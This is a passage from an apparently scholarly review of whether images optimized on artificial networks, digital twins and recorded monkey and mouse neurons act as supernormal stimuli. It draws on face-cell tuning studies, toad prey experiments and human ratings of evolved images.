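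Artificial networks provide the clearest evidence that a detector's response can keep rising beyond the range of inputs it normally receives, although units in some early layers show no significant excess. The evidence that partial cues are enough is weaker. The loudspeaker image suggests that some features can produce a response without the whole object, but the face units in Baek and colleagues' untrained networks responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects. Missing penalties allow the excess but do not cause it. Training on photographs leaves it unchecked and adversarial training seems to reduce it, but random weights can produce it without training. The response also loses part of its usual meaning, as a highly active category unit may not even determine the network's label. People can still use optimized images to predict how units will respond to photographs.

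## Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Unlike a unit in an artificial network, a living neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image is shown, its response weakens with repetition, and researchers can test it only until the monkey loses interest. Ponce and colleagues designed their search to work within these limits. They recorded mostly from the inferotemporal cortex, a region on the lower side of the brain where many cells respond to complex shapes such as faces and hands.

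### The closed loop

Each picture began as an image code, a list of 4,096 numbers that the image generator turned into a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The first 40 codes produced grey textures. The monkey earned drops of water or juice for keeping its eyes on a small spot while the pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each, with a short blank in between. Each code's score was the neuron's spike count for its picture minus the neuron's background rate.

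A computer then assembled the next 40 codes. It kept the ten with the highest scores unchanged and made 30 new ones, each taking three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from another. A code's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to exp(z/2), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded the generation's average. A code two standard deviations above average was about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. Each number in a new code then had a one in four chance of a random change. The loop ran for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

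Every generation also included 40 reference images, mostly photographs. For the neuron described at the start, the response to synthetic images rose by about 52 spikes a second over the session, while the response to reference images fell by about 16. Ponce and colleagues attribute the fall to adaptation. The same reference images were repeated, while most of the synthetic ones were new. Tinbergen had the same problem with his red-patched model. The comparison two days later avoids this problem because each picture appeared 10 to 12 times.

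They also tried the method in the primary visual cortex, the first visual area, where they could check the results by measuring each cell's preferred edge angle with striped patterns. In six experiments, the dominant angles in the synthetic images correlated with the cells' measured preferences at an average of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled.

### How often the synthetic images won

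The published study covers 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of them, but an increase was easy to achieve because the search started from grey textures. The highest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the highest response to a natural one in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image drew the stronger response in 24 of those. In the other 21 experiments, the difference was not significant.

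The preprint had reported 35 experiments in five monkeys. The difference was significant in 16, and the synthetic image evoked the stronger response in all but two. The preprint also gives results for each monkey, which vary considerably. The responses in the table are in spikes per second.

| Monkey | Experiments | Highest response, synthetic | Highest response, natural | Ratio | Significant differences |
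|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri | 15 | 279.0 | 236.6 | 1.18 | 9 |
| Gu | 4 | 122.4 | 121.4 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Ge | 6 | 157.0 | 169.9 | 0.92 | 3, of which 1 favoured the synthetic image |
| B3 | 4 | 213.1 | 169.9 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Y1 | 6 | 156.4 | 146.3 | 1.07 | 1 |

These ratios are much smaller than the goldfish unit's 1.79, and they may still slightly overstate the synthetic images' advantage. They use the highest response to any single showing, which depends partly on chance, and the synthetic images had more chances to produce an unusually high one. Suppose a run of 200 generations used a reference set of 108 images, as some did. The best photograph would appear about 74 times, while the later generations would supply thousands of nearly optimal synthetic images. The highest of 74 noisy readings lies about 2.4 standard deviations above their average, and the highest of 4,000 about 3.6. The highest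 response would therefore tend to come from a synthetic image even if the best photograph were just as effective.

Averaging over repeated showings removes most of this problem. Ponce and colleagues did this in one session with monkey Ri, comparing synthetic images with more than 2,550 natural ones. The best synthetic image drew 130 spikes a second and the best natural image 104, a ratio of 1.25. Any remaining luck should have favoured the natural images, because there were many more of them.

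In a similar session with monkey Ge, photographs of the masked caretaker evoked an average of four more spikes a second than the synthetic images, a difference of 3.7 per cent of the site's maximum. The monkey saw her every day, and the site's synthetic images look somewhat like her. Few experimenters would think to include such a photograph in a general set of faces, places and objects, and nobody knows which familiar sight might be missing from the set for the other sites.

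A 25 per cent lead over the best of 2,550 photographs is weak evidence that an optimized image drives a neuron more strongly than anything the monkey has seen. If a neuron's highest natural response grows with the number of images as it does for linear units, the best of about 210,000 unrelated photographs would match the optimized image. A monkey that shifts its gaze three times a second for twelve hours a day takes in about 47 million views a year. Many of those views are nearly identical, and cortical neurons are not linear, so this does not prove that the monkey has seen a more effective image.

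Ponce and colleagues searched more widely by using an artificial neural network to find the photographs most similar to a site's synthetic image in collections of 60,000 and 100,300. They then showed the monkey the ten closest matches. In monkey Ri, these photographs drew an average of 31 spikes a second, while the last generation of synthetic images drew 59. The difference was in the same direction but smaller in the other two monkeys tested. These results make it less likely that an ordinary photograph would have drawn a stronger response than the synthetic images, though the photographs the network ranks closest may not be the ones that excite the neuron most.

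The published article is more cautious about this than the preprint. Ponce and colleagues apply the phrase "super stimuli" only to units in an artificial network. When discussing neurons, they write that their images might lie on "tuning axes that extend beyond anything the animal would normally encounter".

### Directions in a space of faces

A tuning axis is a direction in a space of features. Each face can be described by a list of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the hair, and the average face can be placed at zero. A cell tuned to a direction responds according to how far a face lies along it. If x is the list of measurements for a face, u is the cell's direction and k is a positive constant, the simplest version is

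r(x) = r₀ + k u·x.

A caricature multiplies every departure from the average by some number a greater than 1, which changes the response by

r(ax) − r(x) = (a − 1) k u·x.

The change is positive when u·x is positive, meaning that the cell already responded more to the original face than to the average face. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for the average face and 30 for a face with wide-set eyes. Doubling that face's difference from the average would raise the rate to 40. If a face with narrow-set eyes drew 10 spikes a second, the same exaggeration would lower the rate to zero. A cell tuned to one particular face would instead respond most to that face and less to a caricature of it.

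Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, measured this kind of tuning directly. They used brain scans of three macaques to find the middle face patch, a small area where 94 per cent of the cells they recorded were selective for faces. They then showed cartoon faces, which on average drew responses 83 per cent as strong as those to real faces. Every 117 milliseconds, they randomly changed nineteen features of the cartoon, such as iris size, eyebrow slant and the proportions of the head, each of which could take one of eleven values.

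Nine in ten cells were tuned to at least one feature, and those cells were tuned to about three each. In 62 per cent of the tuning curves, the response peaked at one end of the range. A third of the cells responded most to the largest irises. At some ends of the ranges, the eyes nearly merged or touched the edges of the face, and the most extreme head proportions were outside those of any living primate. Two thirds of the curves that peaked at one end were lowest at the other, so these cells behaved roughly as the formula describes.

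Such cells would explain, without assuming a malfunction, why an exaggerated face can evoke a stronger response in the brain than a real one. Freiwald and colleagues point out that a ramp assigns a different firing rate to each value of a feature, so low rates are as informative as high ones. They also found that responses differed most between cells when a feature was extreme, which should make unusual faces easier to tell apart. The strong response to a caricature would then result from measuring how faces differ. It resembles peak shift in that respect, although nobody trained these monkeys to distinguish eye distances.

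Some cells further forward in the temporal lobe seem to use the average face as a reference. Giese and Leopold (2005) compared recordings from inferotemporal cortex with two models of how neurons might encode faces. The better fit was the model in which a neuron's response reflects how far a face departs from the average. A caricature departs further, so this model also predicts a stronger response to exaggeration. However, Freiwald and colleagues note that some cells in this forward region respond most to the average face, and exaggeration should weaken their response. Cells in the middle face patch rarely had their lowest response near the average, so they do not seem to measure distance from it.

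It is also uncertain how far a face can be exaggerated before it stops counting as a face. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, a brain-scanning study of people, suggests that extreme caricatures engage areas that respond to objects in general. A stronger response to a very distorted face might therefore reflect its shape as an object as well as its facial features.

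### Parts and wholes

Tinbergen's findings on sign stimuli suggest that face cells should respond to a few parts of a face and ignore the rest. Freiwald and colleagues tested this by recording from 33 cells while monkeys viewed every combination of seven cartoon face parts, 128 pictures in all. Each cell's firing depended directly on one to four parts. None needed the whole face to respond, and many fired as strongly to some incomplete faces as to the complete one.

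The response to the whole face averaged only 42 per cent of the sum of the responses to its seven parts, far less than Tinbergen's rule of summation would have predicted. This may be partly because a cell's firing rate has an upper limit.

The cells' tuning also depended on the rest of the face. When Freiwald and colleagues removed everything except the feature that a cell was tuned to, 14 of 49 cells lost their tuning. In the others, the tuning curve kept its shape, but changes in the feature had 2.2 times as much effect when the whole face was present. Turning the face upside down also weakened the tuning, and abolished it for eyebrows, although an upside-down eyebrow has much the same shape. A sign stimulus for these cells would have to include roughly where the feature belongs on a face, just as the stickleback's red has to be on its belly.

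The forward face patches depend even less on the whole face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment using realistic pictures of macaques, with the eyes, mouth, head and body swapped between individuals. Neurons in these patches responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations of them. This was unexpected because the patches are thought to encode who a face belongs to.

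### Strong responses to images that are not faces

In the 2022 study that Bhalla discusses, Bardon and colleagues used XDream on face cells and, for comparison, on cells that did not respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Human volunteers then judged the evolved images alongside photographs of faces and other objects.

Photographs that people rated as more face-like also tended to draw stronger responses from the face cells. The evolved images drew strong responses too, but people gave them low ratings. People still rated the images evolved using face cells as slightly more face-like than those evolved using other cells. Bardon and colleagues concluded that face cells are tuned to visual features and not to faces as a category.

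An observer who knew only how fast the cell was firing could make a fair guess at how face-like an ordinary photograph was, but would usually guess wrong for the evolved images. This difference matters more for the comparison with supernormal stimuli than the ratings themselves. It is a clear example of a response no longer indicating what it usually does, provided that "face-like" means face-like to a person.

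Bhalla's objection that the cells were a monkey's and the judges were human concerns this condition. A monkey might see a face where a person sees a brown smear. Related evidence shows that human ratings are an imperfect guide to how face cells respond. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) compared ten objects that happen to look like faces with ten ordinary objects, selected so that people's ratings of how face-like they were matched, at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Face cells still responded more to the illusory faces, though only by about 0.15 standard deviations.

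This result may mean that the cells respond to eye-like and mouth-like parts whether or not the object looks like a face to anyone, which would support Bardon and colleagues. It may instead mean that monkeys see faces in some objects where people don't, which would support Bhalla. A picture that people rate as unlike a face may still look like one to a monkey. Monkeys trained to sort pictures into faces and other things could judge this better.

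### The generator's influence

The generator may explain why Ponce and colleagues' images looked unrealistic, which was part of their case for abstract axes. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that this generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity of one layer of CaffeNet. Codes unlike any used in its training can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no object. Some of the synthetic images contained the same odd patch to the right of centre whatever the neuron, and Ponce and colleagues identified this patch as a fault in the generator.

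In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once on the same recording site to find out how much the generator matters. One search used the original generator, whose pictures tend to look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures of whole objects. They mixed the two sets of pictures so that any change in the neuron or the monkey's attention affected both equally. The results cover 154 sessions in two monkeys, with recordings from V1 (the primary visual cortex), V4 (an intermediate area) and the posterior inferotemporal cortex. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level.

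| Area | Successful searches, texture generator | Successful searches, object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The success rates somewhat understate the object generator's performance, because its first images already drew stronger responses and so left less room for improvement. But the final responses followed much the same pattern. They were much stronger for texture images than for object images in V1 and V4, and did not differ significantly in the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

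An experimenter who had used only the object generator might have wrongly concluded that V1 cells have no preferred image, because that generator could not produce it. In the inferotemporal cortex, the preferred image looks different depending on the generator. For one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird standing on grass, and the site fired about equally for both. Realistic objects can drive many inferotemporal cells just as hard, so the unrealistic look of the 2019 images is weak evidence of what these cells require. These sessions did not include a large set of photographs, so they cannot show whether the realistic generated images also drove cells harder than natural images do.

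Wang and Ponce think the two images from a site work because they share a local feature, such as the curved edge that appears in the bird's neck. Their measurements support this, but the effect is small. On a standard measure of similarity, pairs of images from the same site averaged 0.414 and pairs from different sites averaged 0.397. The difference is statistically reliable because there were so many comparisons, but it doesn't explain most of what the images look like.

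The timing of the spikes also differed. In the inferotemporal cortex, the texture images drew the stronger response between about 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the object images from about 110 milliseconds onwards. Both searches selected images for a high average response between 50 and 200 milliseconds. Searches based on only early or only late spikes might have produced different images, so a neuron's preferred stimulus depends partly on the time window in which the experimenter counts spikes.

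### Ramps and hills

The ramps that Freiwald and colleagues found do not show whether the response keeps rising beyond the largest value tested or peaks and then falls. Wang and Ponce investigated this with the object generator, using the original two monkeys and two more. After each search, they varied the final image in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the response at each step.

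The shape of the curve depended on how well the search had gone. Where the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52 per cent of the curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped and 12 per cent were ramps. Where it had not, 25 per cent were bell-shaped and 36 per cent were ramps. The simplest explanation is that a successful search ends near a peak in the firing rate, where a change in any direction lowers the rate, while a failed search stops partway up.

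This limits the straight-line formula for face cells. A cell's response may rise steadily along a feature direction across ordinary and moderately exaggerated faces, so that a caricature drives it harder. With more exaggeration, the response should level off or fall, as the gull chicks' pecking did when the rod became too thick. However, Wang and Ponce varied generated images rather than cartoon features, and they didn't test the same cells, so nobody has yet tested whether the ramps Freiwald found eventually stop rising.

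The monkey experiments therefore support the claim that responses keep rising outside the normal range, though only for some cells and by modest amounts. The cartoon features are better evidence of this than the evolved images, because they form a graded series that extends beyond the appearance of any living primate. The evidence for partial cues is also good, as long as the cues include a feature's place on the face. None of these studies tests whether a missing penalty causes the excess, because nobody controlled what the monkeys had seen or the consequences of their mistakes. Tuning to directions fits better with the idea that responses are exaggerated because the cells' function is to distinguish between things. People can no longer judge how face-like an evolved picture is from a face cell's firing, but it is unknown whether the firing misleads the monkey.

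## Images designed through a model of the brain

Ponce and colleagues optimized images by testing them on living neurons, without gradients. Other neuroscientists record a neuron's responses to thousands of pictures and fit an artificial network, called a digital twin, that predicts those responses. They then optimize images on the network, where a program can calculate every gradient and run a million extra trials without involving the animal. At the end, they show the optimized images to the animal.

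That last step matters because only a recording can distinguish a real excess from an error in the twin's prediction. The search maximizes that prediction, so it tends to pick images whose responses the twin overestimates. Suppose the true responses to 1,000 candidate images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the twin's errors follow another, independent of the first, with the same spread. The highest true response will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The highest prediction will be about 4.6 above it, but on average half of that is error, so the neuron's response to the chosen image will be only about 2.3, well below its response to the best image.

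### Mouse visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and their colleagues carried out the whole cycle in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). On the first day they showed 5,000 photographs to an awake mouse while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex (V1). They trained the twin and optimized the images overnight, then found the same neurons again on later days and showed the mouse the optimized images. The twin had a three-layer core shared by all the neurons and a separate final stage for each neuron. It also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed, which affect the responses but which the experimenters could not control.

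In each of five mice, the researchers chose 150 neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, so the results don't represent V1 as a whole. The optimized images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, whereas textbooks describe V1 cells as preferring a small striped patch that fades at the edges. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more to their optimized image than to the best such patch, and the difference was significant for 93 of them. Only two neurons responded significantly more to the patch.

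Responses to photographs were harder to exceed. The experimenters used the twin to screen 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the size and position of the optimized image and matched to its contrast, and showed each neuron the crop with the highest predicted response. The optimized image drew the stronger response in 114 of 150 neurons. The difference was significant in 52 of them, while another 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph. In the other 87, the difference could have been chance. The test slightly favors the optimized image, because screening with the twin may have missed a photograph that would have drawn a stronger response.

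The twin's predictions correlated with the measured responses to the optimized images at 0.68 on average. This shows that the twin predicted fairly well which images would excite a neuron more, but not how far the responses to optimized images exceeded those to natural ones, because a twin that doubled every response would still have a correlation of 1. The twin predicted that an average of two photographs in 5,000 would reach three quarters of the optimized image's activation, which suggests that its predicted activation for the optimized image was very roughly a third higher than for the best photograph. The best crops also closely resembled the optimized images, so these neurons seem to prefer a purer version of something common in natural scenes.

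A later mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, tested whether a twin can also predict which changes to the preferred image affect the neuron's response. It used variants of the optimized image that the twin predicted would still excite the neuron strongly. As controls, the experimenters altered the optimized image in random directions, keeping each control closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than any of the variants. The controls drew only 55 per cent as much activity as the variants. A twin can thus correctly identify a family of effective images, even if its estimates of their exact strength are inaccurate.

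### Monkey area V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tried to push the responses of recording sites in V4 beyond their usual range, a goal they called "stretching". MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019) describes how they started from a network trained to label photographs, matched its units to the recorded sites, and generated images to excite a chosen site. The sites responded about 40 per cent more to these images than to ordinary ones. In a harder task, the researchers tried to excite one site without exciting its neighbours, and for most sites they managed this with little increase in the neighbours' activity.

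Two details make the 40 per cent harder to interpret. The ordinary images were computer-rendered objects pasted at random positions on unrelated photographic backgrounds, according to Ren and Bashivan (2024), who reanalysed recordings from V4 in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*. A monkey's natural surroundings are far more varied. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* that each electrode probably picked up several neurons at once, so an intricate image may combine the preferences of different cells.

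The model's predictions were much less accurate for the synthetic images, at about 54 per cent compared with nearly 90 per cent for ordinary ones, according to MIT. Ren and Bashivan found that a standard network predicted 85 per cent of sites well on ordinary images, with a correlation above 0.6, but only 38 per cent on synthetic ones. For another 40 per cent of sites, the correlation on synthetic images was below 0.4. When they fitted their model to the synthetic images instead, it predicted those better but was almost useless for ordinary ones.

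These figures don't contradict the measured gain. The search can raise a site's activity as long as the model correctly predicts the direction in which to change the picture, even if it mispredicts how far the response will rise or which of two effective pictures is better. But the figures do mean that a twin's predictions are not a reliable measure of the size of an excess. Ren and Bashivan also found that models with almost identical overall scores could make widely different predictions for individual images, so a good score on ordinary pictures doesn't show that a model is the right one to use for the search.

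Ren and Bashivan found that most adversarially trained networks predicted responses to synthetic images better than the ordinary versions of the same networks, and that intermediate strengths of training worked best. Willeke and colleagues built their V4 twin on an adversarially trained network and separated the spikes of individual neurons. In each session, they picked the six neurons whose responses the twin predicted best. On the same day, they tested each neuron with its optimized image and the seven most promising crops from 5,000 photographs.

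Willeke and colleagues tested the images on 55 neurons in one monkey, and the optimized images reliably drew stronger responses than the natural crops. The twin's average correlation with the recordings was 0.61 for both ordinary photographs and the new images. This may not mean that the problem in the earlier V4 work is solved, because the new set included the natural crops as well as optimized images, and the neurons were the ones the twin already predicted best. The predicted firing rates were also sometimes on the wrong scale. The team attributes this to slow drifts in the neurons' overall activity, which would distort a predicted firing rate even if the twin had the neuron's preferences right.

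### The images that activate a neuron least

Images can also be optimized to lower a neuron's activity, because many cortical neurons fire steadily while a monkey looks at a blank grey screen. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues did this in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a 2025 preprint, and the final version is Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026). They fitted digital twins to neurons in macaque V1 and V4, optimized images to raise or lower activity, and ranked about 1.28 million photographs for each neuron. They looked for the least activating images only for neurons with graded responses, which included 168 of the 205 V4 neurons with accurate twins. The other neurons were nearly silent for most pictures, so their activity could not fall much further.

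The least activating photographs resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did, according to a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. If a low response meant only that the preferred feature was missing, they should have been a random assortment. A certain kind of contour might suppress one V4 neuron, while a certain texture or combination of colours might suppress another. The study found no consistent relation between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it.

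For the graded neurons, the response to a picture is very roughly

r ≈ r₀ + a m − b l,

where m is the picture's similarity to the most activating image, l its similarity to the least activating one, r₀ a constant, and a and b positive weights. A fit of this type explained 23 per cent of the variation in the twins' predictions for V4, and only 4 per cent when random images replaced the two extremes. The formula has the same form as Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap score for trained animals, but nobody knows why a V4 neuron should be suppressed by one texture and not another. Most of the variation also remains unexplained.

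When certain features suppress a neuron's firing, an image can produce a stronger response by leaving them out. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a grey screen, its preferred feature adds up to 15 spikes, and its suppressive feature removes up to 10. A good photograph might add 12 spikes but lose 4 because it also contains some of the suppressive feature, for a total of 28. An optimized image that adds 15 and loses none reaches 35, which is 25 per cent higher. Four of the seven extra spikes come from leaving out the suppressive feature. Someone who saw only the optimized image would look for an exaggerated feature and miss the effect of the absent one. The gulls' apparent fear of large dummy eggs posed a similar problem.

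The low end also limits how far an image can be called supernormal for a whole visual area, because a picture that strongly excites one neuron often suppresses others. The twins predicted the same pattern when the extreme images from one monkey's neurons were tested on the other's. The study found similar low ends in three visual areas of the mouse.

The evidence for the minima is weaker than for the maxima because no animal saw the images optimized to suppress its neurons. The study relied on two indirect checks instead. Among test pictures the monkeys had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response tended to push graded neurons below their resting rate. Second networks also evaluated the extreme images, and their predictions agreed with those of the first. For V4, the second network had a different design, which makes the agreement stronger evidence given how much Ren and Bashivan's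 models differed. But it was trained on the same recordings, so it could share any error caused by gaps in them.

The preprint said that matching contrast ensured that differences in response reflected features, but the final version says that contrast may still play some part, particularly in suppression. *A tale of two tails* independently supports the general finding, reporting that neurons in primate visual cortex have preferred and "anti-preferred" natural images.

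### A predicted response in the human face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, released in May 2026, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent tested their images only on a model of the brain. TRIBE v2 uses the activity of a second network, trained on video, to predict the signal that a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Bladon and Bent optimized still greyscale images to raise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things, while keeping the average predicted response elsewhere low. They compared the result with two pictures of faces and with random noise.

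| Picture | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimized image is 4.2 times that to the photograph, and Bladon and Bent call the optimized image a super-stimulus. As with the goldfish unit, however, the ratio depends on where zero lies, and TRIBE v2's zero is roughly the average signal, since its predictions are roughly in standard deviations from that average. Measured from the response to noise, the ratio is 3.6. It is safer to report the difference between the two predictions, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

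The reference set is a bigger problem. Walker and Sinz screened 5,000 photographs to find a strong comparison for each optimized image, whereas Bladon and Bent used a single portrait. They also turned it grey and repeated it as 64 identical video frames, although TRIBE v2 was trained on ordinary video. A different portrait, or a clip of someone talking, might have scored much higher. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the two faces serve only to indicate the scale of the effect. Their data are therefore too limited to support their remark that the optimized image drives the model harder than photographs can.

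No one has shown the image to a person in a scanner. Bladon and Bent warn that such extremes may exploit quirks of the two networks. For example, their colour version scored slightly higher, at 0.343, with a fine pink and teal texture laid over the face. In monkey V4, the measured gain was about 40 per cent for sites chosen one at a time. The human face area contains a great many neurons with different preferences, so a single image is unlikely to suit them all, and a fourfold response in a real brain would be very surprising.

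The result shows that TRIBE v2 can predict a stronger response in the face area than it predicts for this photograph. The model has also learned something about faces, because all five searches produced eyes, noses or mouths without an image generator to supply them. Searches for a motion area produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, which fits what neuroscientists know about that area. The optimized image is therefore a reasonable candidate for an experiment. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* shows that such an experiment is feasible. Researchers used a model to pick the most promising of 72,000 photographs for several brain regions, generated synthetic images for the same regions, and then scanned people who looked at them. The measured activity matched the targets well. Adding the face area's optimized image to a similar set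 would show how much of the predicted increase occurs in people's brains.

Where researchers tested optimized images on real neurons, the recordings support the claim that a neuron's response can rise beyond what ordinary images produce, though usually by a modest amount and not in every neuron. They provide little evidence about partial cues, since V1 and V4 neurons already respond to fragments such as edges and textures. No experiment here tested whether a missing penalty explains the neurons' excess response, but that explanation fits the twins rather well. Fitting corrects a twin's mistakes only on the pictures the animal saw, and the search then moves to images where those mistakes remain uncorrected. The last claim, that the response loses its usual meaning, also applies more clearly to the twin than to the neuron. A twin's output normally predicts brain activity, and in the 2019 V4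 experiment it did so much less accurately for synthetic images. What information the monkey normally gets from a V4 neuron's firing is still unknown, so nobody can say whether an optimized image makes that firing misleading.

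## From one cell to the whole animal

Ethologists measured behavior, such as how often a gull chick pecked at a striped rod. The optimized-image studies measure how fast neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire, usually while the monkey just keeps its eyes on a spot and waits for juice. This firing is one stage between seeing and acting, so a stronger response there leads to a stronger action only if the later stages pass the increase on.

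### How much one cell matters

Suppose 1,000 cells each fire an average of 20 times a second in response to an ordinary picture. Each cell's rate varies independently between showings, with a standard deviation of 5 spikes a second. An optimized image doubles one cell's average rate and leaves the rest unchanged.

If the next stage of the brain averages all 1,000 cells, the average rises from 20 to 20.02. The average normally varies by 5/√1,000, or about 0.16, so the increase is an eighth of its normal variation. An animal using this average to pick the optimized image from a pair would be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If the next stage follows only the one excited cell, the increase is four times that cell's normal variation, and the animal would almost always be right.

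If a different image raises every cell's rate by 0.5, someone recording from a single cell would hardly notice, because the change is only a tenth of that cell's variation. But the average across cells also rises by 0.5, which is about three times the average's own variation, and the animal would choose correctly 99 per cent of the time. A small change across many cells can therefore affect behaviour more than a much larger change in one.

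Real brains probably fall between these extremes. Neighbouring cells often share preferences, so an image optimized for one is likely to excite others. Their random variation is also partly shared, so averaging their responses removes less of it. In *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli*, Bhalla recalls an old argument against relying on single cells: if only one cell signalled your grandmother, you could no longer recognize her after that cell died.

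Changing the activity of a whole brain region can alter perception. In *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, Elson and colleagues describe earlier research in which an electric current applied to the right fusiform face area made faces look distorted. But a current affects many cells at once.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to linking particular neurons with behaviour. In 2020, other researchers fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category, for example from a human face towards a monkey's. Both people and monkeys responded to the alterations as predicted. However, the changes were easy to see, and shifting a response from one category to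 another does not necessarily make it stronger than the response to a natural example.

### Toads and worm-like dummies

Toads are a rare case in which researchers have tested the same kinds of dummy on both neurons and behaviour. The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert placed common toads in a glass container and moved simple shapes around them. A toad turns towards possible prey before it snaps, so he counted the turns. When thin stripes moved lengthwise, as a worm crawls, the toads turned more often towards longer ones, up to a limit, but they turned less often towards longer ones when the stripes moved broadside.

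Ewert and his colleagues also recorded from the toads' brains. The cells that carry signals from the eye did not distinguish worm-like from broadside movement as the toads did, but the responses of one class of cells in the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, varied with shape much as the toads' turning did. After damage to a neighbouring region, the pretectum, toads tried to catch broadside stripes and even large objects they would normally avoid. The pretectum probably inhibits the response to such objects in undamaged toads. The toad's choice of prey therefore depends on how several groups of cells interact, and a dummy could become more effective by exciting one group or by failing to excite another.

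The cells' responses match the toad's behaviour only approximately. Many recordings came from immobilized toads, which could not turn, and a free toad's turning also depends on hunger. Ewert mainly compared dummies with each other, so the stronger response to a long stripe than to a short one does not prove that toads would respond more to the long stripe than to a live worm. Even so, the toad experiments have an advantage over those on monkey cortex, because researchers agree on which behaviour the toad cells help to control.

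### Where monkeys look

For monkeys, the nearest equivalent is a study of gaze. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Ponce and colleagues (2021) evolved images using 128 recording sites in two monkeys, from the early visual areas to the inferotemporal cortex. Separately, they showed the monkeys 5,223 photographs for a second each and let them look anywhere on the screen. They cut out the patch around the first place each monkey looked and used AlexNet to measure how similar the patch was to the evolved images.

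They used two controls. One was a set of patches from the same positions in other photographs, which the monkey had not chosen to look at. The other was a set of pictures that the generator made after the researchers shuffled the numbers in the evolved image codes. The table gives the median similarity for each monkey, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Generated images | Patches the monkeys looked at | Other patches |
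|---|---|---|
| Evolved from neurons | 0.47 and 0.46 | 0.42 and 0.41 |
| Made from shuffled codes | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.39 and 0.39 |

The evolved images were most similar to the patches that the monkeys looked at, and Rose and colleagues conclude that these images contain features that matter to the monkeys' behaviour. However, the evolved and shuffled images were both about 0.05 more similar to those patches than to the others. The places that attracted the monkeys were more like the generator's pictures in general, and these figures do not show that the neurons' guidance strengthened the link with gaze.

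Their analysis of what the pictures contained is more persuasive. A separate network labelled animals more often in the patches the monkeys looked at than in the other patches, and more often in the evolved images than in the shuffled ones. This suggests that neurons respond more to animal features and that monkeys look at them more, but it doesn't show that a stronger neural response leads to more looking. The monkeys never chose between an evolved image and a photograph, so a direct test would be to show the two side by side and record which one the monkey looks at.

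### What people see in the evolved images

People can describe what they see, which makes their perception easier to study. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) ran six online tests, mainly with 39 images evolved using the responses of monkey face cells and 47 evolved using the responses of cells that did not prefer faces. They also redrew photographs of faces with the generator that made these images, to check whether its style alone made faces hard to recognize. The table compares four of the tests.

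| Test | Photographs of faces | Redrawn faces | Evolved from face cells | Evolved from other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the image as "face" in one word | 7% | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Chose "face" when it was among five labels | 97% | Almost always | 44% | 27% |
| Said the image contained a face | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% |
| Average rating for likeness to a face, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

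The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely described even a real photograph as "face". They preferred more specific words such as "woman", "man" and "girl". The redrawn faces are a better comparison, and people called those "face" 30 per cent of the time. Answers to the direct question of whether the image contained a face also show a clear gap, which the generator's style cannot explain.

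The most common description of the images from face cells was "monkey", at 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for images from other cells. Since the cells belonged to monkeys, this somewhat supports the objection that a monkey might see a face where a person does not. But people gave photographs of monkey faces average ratings of at least 3, so the evolved images did not look like clear monkey faces either.

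A cell's response to an image can differ greatly from how people perceive it. One cell fired an average of 64 spikes a second above its background rate in response to its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. People described one of these evolved images as "face" only 19 per cent of the time and as "monkey" 16 per cent.

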